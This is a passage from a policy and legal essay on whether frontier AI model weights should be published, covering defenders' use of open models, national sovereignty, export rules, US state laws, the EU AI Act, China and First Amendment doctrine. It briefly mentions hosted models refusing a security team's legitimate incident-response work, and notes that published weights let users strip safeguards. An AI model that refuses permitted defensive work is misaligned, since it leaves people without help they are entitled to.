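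The case also doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the best models, because GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the leading closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks. A limit covering only models more dangerous than GLM-5.2 would still have let Hugging Face use it, but a stricter limit might have taken away the company's best option.

Closed-model companies could solve part of the problem by letting vetted security teams past their filters. They would have to vet the teams in advance, since a company can't wait for approval during a break-in. Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data and its own credentials to an outside company. But many smaller victims couldn't run GLM-5.2 themselves because it needs several expensive chips, so a hosted model that accepted the work might be more useful to them than free weights.

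### Countries that cannot train their own models

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, poorer countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some users will turn to unofficial channels that nobody monitors. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of these offer the graphics chips that most AI runs on. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A country that can't train a model can still download a small open one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own needs.

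The evidence for unofficial channels is indirect. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and in one survey 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions on things they want, but not how many would do so to get a restricted model's weights. The paper also acknowledges that the benefits and dangers of open weights are inseparable, because the same file that gives a country independence lets users remove the safeguards.

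A limit on publishing frontier weights would affect some countries much more than others. A country with only ordinary servers couldn't run a model like Kimi K3 anyway, though it might lose smaller models that other developers would have distilled from it. Countries with enough chips to run a large model but not to train one would lose more.

Independence became more pressing after the US order against Anthropic's models. In April, CNAS (2026) had argued that sovereignty means continuity in a crisis and that American companies could offer more resilient services than most domestic alternatives. Two months later, the American government interrupted such a service. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen the day after that.

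But free weights can create a new dependence. Another article in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter African telephone networks. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a rival supplier to regain some bargaining power. A country that builds its public services around one family of models may find it similarly hard to switch.

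New weights may also become unavailable. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Foreign users might then be able to rent the strongest Chinese models but not download them, and would be as exposed as Anthropic's customers were in June.

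*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments to prepare for such changes by storing weights they have lawfully obtained and keeping the machines to run them. This sensible advice protects access only to models a country already has. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models itself, which would give other countries a second source, though not for models too dangerous for anyone to publish.

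### A few firms with the strongest models

If one company controlled the only model that could do much of a country's research or defend its networks, it could decide who used the model and on what terms. Governments might also find it hard to regulate a company they relied on. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and Brookings fears that the models' owners would capture the regulators. Publishing the weights is an unusually strong remedy because the owner can't take them back when its interests change.

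But publication spreads this power unevenly. People still need machines to run a large model, and a few cloud companies own many of them. The developer also chooses which version to publish. Moonshot, for example, trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking skills than the one it released.

Publication also gives the model to powerful governments. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Amodei considers it irrelevant whether that state's own models are open, since the most dangerous one may be trained in secret. It matters more whether developers in other countries publish theirs, because an authoritarian state that is behind could download a better model than it can build.

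The hardest cases are the strongest models, because they give their owners the most power and are also the most likely to be too dangerous to publish. Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier give most customers an alternative, but they don't remove the leaders' advantage. If a model is too dangerous to publish, a government would have to limit the owner's power in other ways, such as through competition law or a duty to serve customers on equal terms. People who doubt that governments would do this have a serious reason to favour publication, but they would still need to explain why the concentration of power is worse than the harm the weights could do.

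### Who gains from each argument

Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop the models, and Hugging Face distributes them. Buyers want low prices. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because of lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

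Closed-model companies would benefit if regulation held back cheaper rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who warn of regulatory capture. Uren repeats a claim, from an anonymous source close to the administration, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban. OpenAI was warning policymakers about open weights on 22 July and had signed the letter defending open weights by the end of that weekend.

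Techdirt accuses Anthropic of treating "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy and argues that Amodei's proposals would suppress cheap competitors without a ban. It questions what a crackdown on distillation adds to safety if testing catches dangerous models however developers made them. It also warns that compulsory testing could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can afford.

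The point about distillation is fair when it comes to misuse, but Amodei's main reason for the crackdown is to slow the Chinese government's progress in AI, which testing American releases wouldn't do. The worry about cost is more serious for small developers. Amodei would address much of that worry by exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. A small company that built a frontier model would still have to pay for the tests, though they would probably cost much less than the training.

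These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are true. Nvidia would profit from open weights whether or not they helped Hugging Face, and Anthropic would profit from restrictions whether or not a published model could help someone make a virus. Testers can check both claims without trusting either company. Each side's admissions against its own interest also deserve some weight. Companies that profit from open weights accept that they carry distinct risks, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, accepts that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect its industry without stopping misuse.

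## What the law now lets an owner publish

Few governments have a rule against publishing open weights, though they argued about them a great deal in 2026. Suppose a company in California earns $2 billion a year, has customers in Europe, and has trained a frontier model using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. In December 2026 it wants to post the weights on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them. Its testers have found that an altered version of the model can break into defended company networks.

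In the United States, the company can probably release the weights after publishing some documents. The European Union requires more of it and has stronger powers to intervene. If the company were Chinese, officials could stop the release, though they have allowed similar ones so far.

### American export rules and published files

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model. The closest equivalent is export control, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can require a licence to send certain items abroad or to give technology to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Foreigners will download weights from a public website within minutes, so these rules might seem to cover publication.

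US export controls mostly don't apply to published model weights, because they exclude published material. The exclusion, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology and software that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and it lists posting on a public website as one way to publish.

Export controls still apply to some published files, including encryption software that doesn't meet extra conditions and files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun rule is the closer precedent for weights because it specifically covers files that work without anyone having to understand them. BIS could write a similar rule for the weights of dangerous models but has not done so.

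### Is posting the weights an export?

If a model's weights are controlled while they are on the company's machines, publishing them may therefore end that control. But BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the country, in any manner. Uploading the weights to a foreign server seems to fit that definition, and the model isn't public until the upload finishes. On a strict reading, the company exports a controlled item just before the exclusion begins to apply.

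The rules are probably best read as requiring no licence for posting. The exclusion also covers manuscripts and datasets that researchers send to foreign journal editors in the hope of publication, so it protects some steps before publication. It would be of little use to publishers if it didn't cover publication itself. BIS also has a separate definition for encryption software, which treats putting a program online where foreigners can download it as an export unless the publisher takes precautions. BIS would hardly have needed that definition if every upload were already an export. But these arguments rest on the wording of the rules, and nobody has tested them on the weights of a frontier model.

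The exclusion can also penalise caution. Suppose weights were on the control list and a company gave them only to vetted foreign laboratories, under contracts that forbade passing them on. The weights would not count as published, so the company would need a licence for the transfers, whereas it might need none if it gave them to everybody. A company that publishes under its own licence, with limits on redistribution, should check whether those limits disqualify the weights from the exclusion.

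### The 2025 rule on closed weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, BIS had a rule that expressly made this distinction between closed and open weights, but never enforced it. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list under the number 4E091. Government experts had concluded that such models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. BIS also reasoned that any copy kept abroad, even in an allied country, was easier to steal or divert.

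The control began at 10^26 training operations and applied to every destination. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), BIS would refuse applications by default. AGORA's unofficial copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes an exception for firms that were based in approved countries and kept the weights in secure facilities. The rule also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips, and fine-tuned or compressed versions of those models.

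Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that open weights were exempt from the licence requirement. The imagined company would have needed a licence, or a facility secure enough for the exception, to keep a private copy of its weights on its own server in Paris, but it could have published the same file worldwide without either.

Publication would have loosened the control on closed models too. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If somebody had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that level would no longer have been controlled. This exemption was a crude way to account for marginal risk, since restricting a closed model achieves less when foreigners can already download a similar one. But training operations are a poor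 measure of danger, and one developer's decision to publish would have lifted the control on many of its competitors' models.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, an announcement many people mistook for a repeal. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, so as of December 2026 the control list has no such entry.

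### The order against Anthropic

BIS can still single out one company. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak of the models' hacking safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Commerce reversed the order, and the models returned on 1 July.

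The legal basis for Commerce's restriction was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. It also questions whether using a hosted model is an export, since the user never receives the weights. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

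Commerce could reply that customers can distil a hosted model and so copy some of its abilities. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds, but the reversal came about a week later.

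Handing over weights is a much clearer transfer of technology than answering prompts, and the essay accepts that it probably counts as a release. Commerce would therefore have a better case against a company about to send its weights to a foreign customer than it had against Anthropic. But a company that published its weights instead could invoke the exclusion. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion too, which seems doubtful because the public has never been free to copy Anthropic's weights.

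Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of hosted models typically stay in American territory. So in June the government restricted two models whose weights had not left the country, under rules that largely do not cover weights anyone can download.

If the imagined company received such a letter the day before its release, it could argue that posting the weights would take them outside the export rules. It might also have a free-speech defence. But relying on an untested argument would risk prosecution, so most companies would probably wait. A letter the day after the release would achieve very little, since copies would already be abroad. Commerce gave Anthropic no public warning, so a developer can't tell from the published rules whether it will get a letter.

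### A federal review that reportedly leaves out open weights

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the review may be less voluntary in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in all but name.

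Open-weight models may be exempt even from this framework. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that American companies' open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The company therefore has only a press report of the exemption and can't check it against the framework itself.

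If the report is right, the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release matters most when the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Officials might defend the exemption for open-weight models that trail closed ones, as they usually do, because the same abilities will already have appeared in an earlier closed model. That defence doesn't cover a company publishing a model at the frontier. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

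### California, New York and Illinois

The company must also meet state requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The company meets both tests. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage in one incident. By the time it releases a new model, which includes posting weights for others to copy, it must also publish a report on that model with a summary of its risk assessment.

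The company doesn't need California's approval to publish weights, but it does have to follow its own framework. If the company promises in that framework not to publish any model that can break into defended networks, posting such a model's weights would violate SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the company's annual revenue. The company could also change the framework, as long as it published the new version with its reasons, so the law does more to expose a reckless release than to prevent one.

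A company must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but if it has published the model's weights, it will often learn of an attack from the victim or the news rather than from its own logs.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' November 2026 summary, it also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

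Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 briefing, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor may catch a company that ignores its own safety rules, but an annual audit could come months after the company published the weights. Like the other two laws, SB 315 relies on disclosure and checking and does not require developers to get permission before they publish.

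In 2024 California nearly adopted a stronger rule, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. An early draft also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Nobody can do this with published weights, so legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

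Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The bill would have made the imagined company's test results a strong legal reason not to publish its model's weights, whereas under SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, the results mainly give the company something to disclose.

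### How open-source developers changed a California law

Open-source developers have since shown that they can get California's rules rewritten, though in a case unrelated to model weights. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system makers to ask users their age and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains why this suited Apple and Microsoft better than the volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for compliance even if they had only contributed code.

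After these developers objected, legislators revised the rules with another bill, AB 1856. The bill exempts people who distribute an operating system or app under terms that let others copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

Slater concludes that legal duties should match what a developer knows and controls. For weights, that is a good argument against making the company monitor every downloader, and for making it test the model before release, when it still has complete control. Legislators would be wrong to copy the age law's exemption unchanged, because the freedom to copy and modify the weights is what makes a dangerous release impossible to reverse.

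### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, but not if their models are at the frontier. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Developers below the frontier are exempt from this if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that allows people to use, change and share it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

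A developer loses the exemption if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the imagined company used 30 times as many. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but its own test results would make that difficult. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed that threshold, which may be well before training ends. It must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

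Some of these duties change or disappear once the weights are public. The company can report an incident but can't repair the copies that caused it. Protecting the weights against theft becomes pointless, and the company has to do almost all of its risk reduction before release. The Act's preamble notes that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards.

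The company doesn't need the Commission's permission to publish. But a developer that found a serious risk, did nothing about it and published anyway would probably be breaking the law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand changes, restrict a model's availability, order a recall, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this company that could mean about $60 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

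A recall order could remove the official download page and pressure European hosting companies, but it wouldn't reach copies on private machines. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can recall. The Commission can address that criticism only by using its new powers before the weights are published, and the notice it receives gives it a chance to do so.

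A developer might try to avoid the Act with a licence that excludes Europeans, as Meta has done for some Llama models. That could reduce the developer's legal exposure, but it would do little to protect Europeans, because an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against them.

### China

If the company were based in Hangzhou, it would face a stricter rule for hosted services and a less certain one for weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every public-facing AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it launches. More than 700 models had met these requirements by the end of 2025. The rules are aimed at services offered to the public in China, and it is less clear that they cover a company that only posts weights for others to run.

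China's official policy favours openness, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees a tension in it that the government hasn't resolved. In July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for ensuring "security and controllability". Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't consider them an unacceptable risk.

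China has reasons to allow open models. They have spread Chinese technology around the world, attracted investors to Chinese start-ups and undercut expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. A threat to Chinese computer networks seems more likely to change it. If so, officials might intervene over test results like the imagined company's.

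On 16 October 2026, China announced draft export controls that could turn this informal power into a formal one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later, so the draft had not stopped major releases by then.

For the imagined company, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Jurisdiction | What the company must do | Can officials stop publication? | Status |
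|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Nothing specific to weights | Perhaps, by a letter sent before release | In force, but untested on published weights |
| US federal review | Reportedly nothing | No formal power | Voluntary, and the framework is unpublished |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report on the model, report incidents | No, but they can seek penalties | In force |
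| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No, but they can seek penalties | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | No approval required | From the start of 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Yes, by restricting the model, though no approval is required | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
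| China, if the company were Chinese | Pass an assessment and register before offering a public service | Yes, by legal or informal means | Service rules in force, export limits proposed |

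## Whether publishing weights is a constitutional right in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If publishing weights is speech, a developer can challenge a limit on it in court and may well win. If it isn't, the government needs little more than a sensible reason for the limit. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, or on the text that language models produce. Judges have had few chances to consider weights under export law, because it excludes published files. According to the Harvard Law Review, that exclusion is a way of writing First Amendment values into the export rules.

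A judge would probably begin by asking whether weights are speech, a tool for speech or neither. The answer largely determines how good a reason the government needs:

| Level of review | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule targets speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary |
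| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule has another target but burdens speech | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a reasonably close fit |
| Rational basis | The rule affects no speech or other fundamental right | A legitimate aim that the rule could plausibly serve |

Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and nearly always win under rational-basis review. If a rule requires permission before publication, the judge must also decide whether it is a prior restraint and whether its procedure is fair enough.

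### What courts have decided about computer code

The argument for constitutional protection starts with a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued in the 1990s after the State Department refused him permission to publish the program or a paper about it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the trial judge ruled for Bernstein and even counted object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, as protected language. The appeals court also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code, which programmers write and read. It reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as economists do in graphs, and that code doesn't lose its protection merely because it also makes a computer do something.

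| Case | What the court decided | Force today |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | The First Amendment protects encryption source code, and the export licence was an unlawful prior restraint | None, because the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | It protects encryption source code, but what the code does counts when a court weighs the government's reasons | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
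| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | It covers code that defeats the copy protection on DVDs, but a judge may still forbid people to distribute that code | Binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Third Circuit, 2026) | It does not protect purely functional code | Binding in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware |

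The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled. Rozenshtein says the State Department settled with Bernstein, while Mark and Scher say the government withdrew the case. Judges still cite the opinion, but a developer in California can't rely on it as precedent.

Establishing that code is speech may achieve little by itself. In *Corley*, the court accepted that the publisher's code was speech but still ruled against the publisher, because the order against it targeted what the code did.

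The New Jersey case is the newest of the four and probably the worst for publishers of weights. In 2018 the state made it a crime to give code for 3D-printing a gun to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a Richmond law journal. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that anyone with a 3D printer can use the company's files to make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, a summary by a gun-control group, explains that someone who claims protection for code must show that the law burdens an actual expressive use of it, not just a possible one. The court compared code to navigational charts, which other courts have refused to protect.

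Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the company lost because it hadn't presented enough facts to prove its code was expressive, so an AI developer with better facts might win. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case and decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness. Even if the company won that point, a language model's owner would still have to show that weights communicate something.

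### Whether anyone speaks through weights

Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment doesn't generally protect publishing model weights. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but they use weights almost entirely to run models, and even an expert can't tell what a list of billions of numbers means. Weights might count as scientific data, which can have some protection, but people rarely publish them to describe the world. Rozenshtein also borrows legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, in which the court protected source code because it conveys ideas about programming. Kerr replied that a padlock also conveys ideas about padlocks, and robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob one, so by this reasoning the First Amendment would cover everything.

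Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein extended this argument later in 2024, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They add that no person writes a model's weights, and that a model's answers aren't its developer's speech either. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about them, or declare that Paul is the best Beatle, though the engineers may all disagree. They argue that a general AI system is a tool for expression, and that the First Amendment protects such tools less strongly than speech. Salib compares this to the protection for loudspeakers. A town can limit their volume, but it can't apply the limit only to its critics.

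Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes the instructions that software follows to run a language model from the weights, which are data. The weights represent a huge collection of human speech, and the developer chooses what goes into it and how much each part counts, as an editor chooses what goes into an anthology. Paradis argues that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, so its weights carry a point of view. The Chinese government evidently agrees, since it reviews both training data and answers for political content.

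Paradis relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) applies this reasoning to a developer's choice of training data, goals and guardrails.

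*Moody* offers weak support for a right to publish weights. The Court didn't finally decide whether either law was valid and sent both cases back to the lower courts, as Teachout (2024) reported. Its remarks on curation were guidance for those courts. They also concerned feeds of posts that people read directly, whereas people who download a model don't read its training data. Dean Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* that some justices seemed to doubt that AI merely extends its user's will, and he was unsure that the First Amendment would stop burdensome AI rules.

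Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms people write to train and run models, but not the weights. A law that stopped developers from publishing weights, but not code or papers, would therefore be easier to defend than one that blocked all three.

### Pictures, music and numbers nobody can read

Paradis argues that weights can't be denied protection just because people need a machine to make sense of them. People also need software to see the picture in a digital photograph's file, yet a government can't ban the photograph on the ground that the file is unreadable.

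Speech also doesn't need a definite message to be protected. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein cite a Supreme Court test for whether conduct conveys a "particularized message" that an audience would probably understand. Instrumental music would often fail this test, yet the First Amendment protects it. In *Hurley*, a 1995 case about a parade, the Court said that a narrow message isn't a condition of protection, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse as examples of protected work without one.

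But both comparisons leave out an important difference. Everyone who decodes the photograph's file gets the picture someone chose, while a person who runs a language model gets an answer to their own request, and the developer may never have thought of the request or the answer. In this respect, weights are more like a piano than a recording. A piano maker's care over the tone can be heard in every piece played on the instrument, but a law on the export of pianos wouldn't normally be a law about music.

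Paradis could reply that a model trained on Fox News, unlike a piano, produces output that expresses strong opinions. That seems right, and it is a good reason to apply strict scrutiny to a law that bans such models for those opinions, but a much weaker reason to apply it to a law about breaking into computers. Moonshot, for instance, made a choice about content when it removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, but it did so to change what the model could do.

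Paradis limits the argument to language models and treats models of Go or protein folding like other scientific data. The argument would therefore do little to protect the publication of a specialised model that designs viruses.

### The rights of people who use a model

A limit on weights can burden users even if publishing them isn't speech. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game, because the ban would stop people from playing it, even though the game's object code has no protection of its own. He doubts that this argument helps most users of AI, since they can use closed or hosted models instead. That answer is weaker for someone whose work a hosted model refuses to help with, as happened to Hugging Face's security team.

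Barthold adds the right to receive information, which matters most for foreign models. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The ruling rested on the constitutional rights of the American readers, so the foreign authors didn't need any. Americans could challenge a ban on downloading Chinese weights on the same ground, but they would still have to persuade a court that weights are the kind of information this right covers.

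The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, sided with the users in June 2026, after the export order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argued that code is still speech, that free expression requires access to tools such as language models, and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It also accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation. EFF was objecting to an arbitrary order about hosted models, so its argument supports clear rules better than it supports a right to publish any weights at all. Ball, who also wants courts to protect frontier AI, wrote that month that lawyers must get beyond "'code is speech' copium" (quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

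A developer also has a free-speech claim that doesn't depend on whether weights count as speech. The government may not punish a company for its opinions, even by withholding something the company has no right to. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by the Cato Institute and three other groups, supported Anthropic's case against the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The next month an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). An official who refused a release licence because the developer had criticised the president would face the same claim.

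### Which level of scrutiny applies

Courts often apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to rules that affect both speech and conduct. The Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning a draft card in protest against the Vietnam War because the government's interest in keeping the draft running smoothly did not depend on what he meant by burning it. Under the test, a rule must further an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare an AI safety law to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

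The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok also favours the government. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it barred from American platforms. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because it was meant to keep a foreign adversary from collecting data on 170 million Americans. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation. If Congress can shut down a large forum for speech for a reason unrelated to its content, it can probably restrict the publication of model weights for such a reason too.

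Whether the reason for a limit is unrelated to content depends partly on the danger it addresses. A law aimed at models that break into networks looks like a rule about conduct, because the output is mostly commands to other computers. A model that helps a novice make a virus mostly gives advice that a person reads, and Mark and Scher think a court could well treat safety tests for such advice as rules about content and apply strict scrutiny. A limit aimed at biology may therefore be harder to defend than one aimed at hacking, even though the stakes are highest in biology.

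The government can sometimes win under strict scrutiny too. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two organisations the United States had designated as terrorist. The Court upheld a ban on this without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the country. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model would similarly give terrorists resources they lack. But the ban in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with the terrorist groups, and a developer that posts weights isn't coordinating with anyone. The case shows that courts will accept a forecast of serious harm, but it gives less support to a limit on publishing to everyone.

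### Licences and prior restraint

American courts are more suspicious of an order not to publish than of punishment after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and lawyers often treat that phrase as the test for such an order.

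The government has met that standard at least once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He reasoned that people killed in a nuclear war would lose their freedom of speech too. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the order, and it doesn't bind other judges.

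*Progressive* is a useful precedent for people who want to restrict the publication of weights, because the government won even though the danger lay in the future and depended on what readers did. But the order became pointless once somebody else published, and an order against one developer would also become pointless if a foreign rival released an equivalent model.

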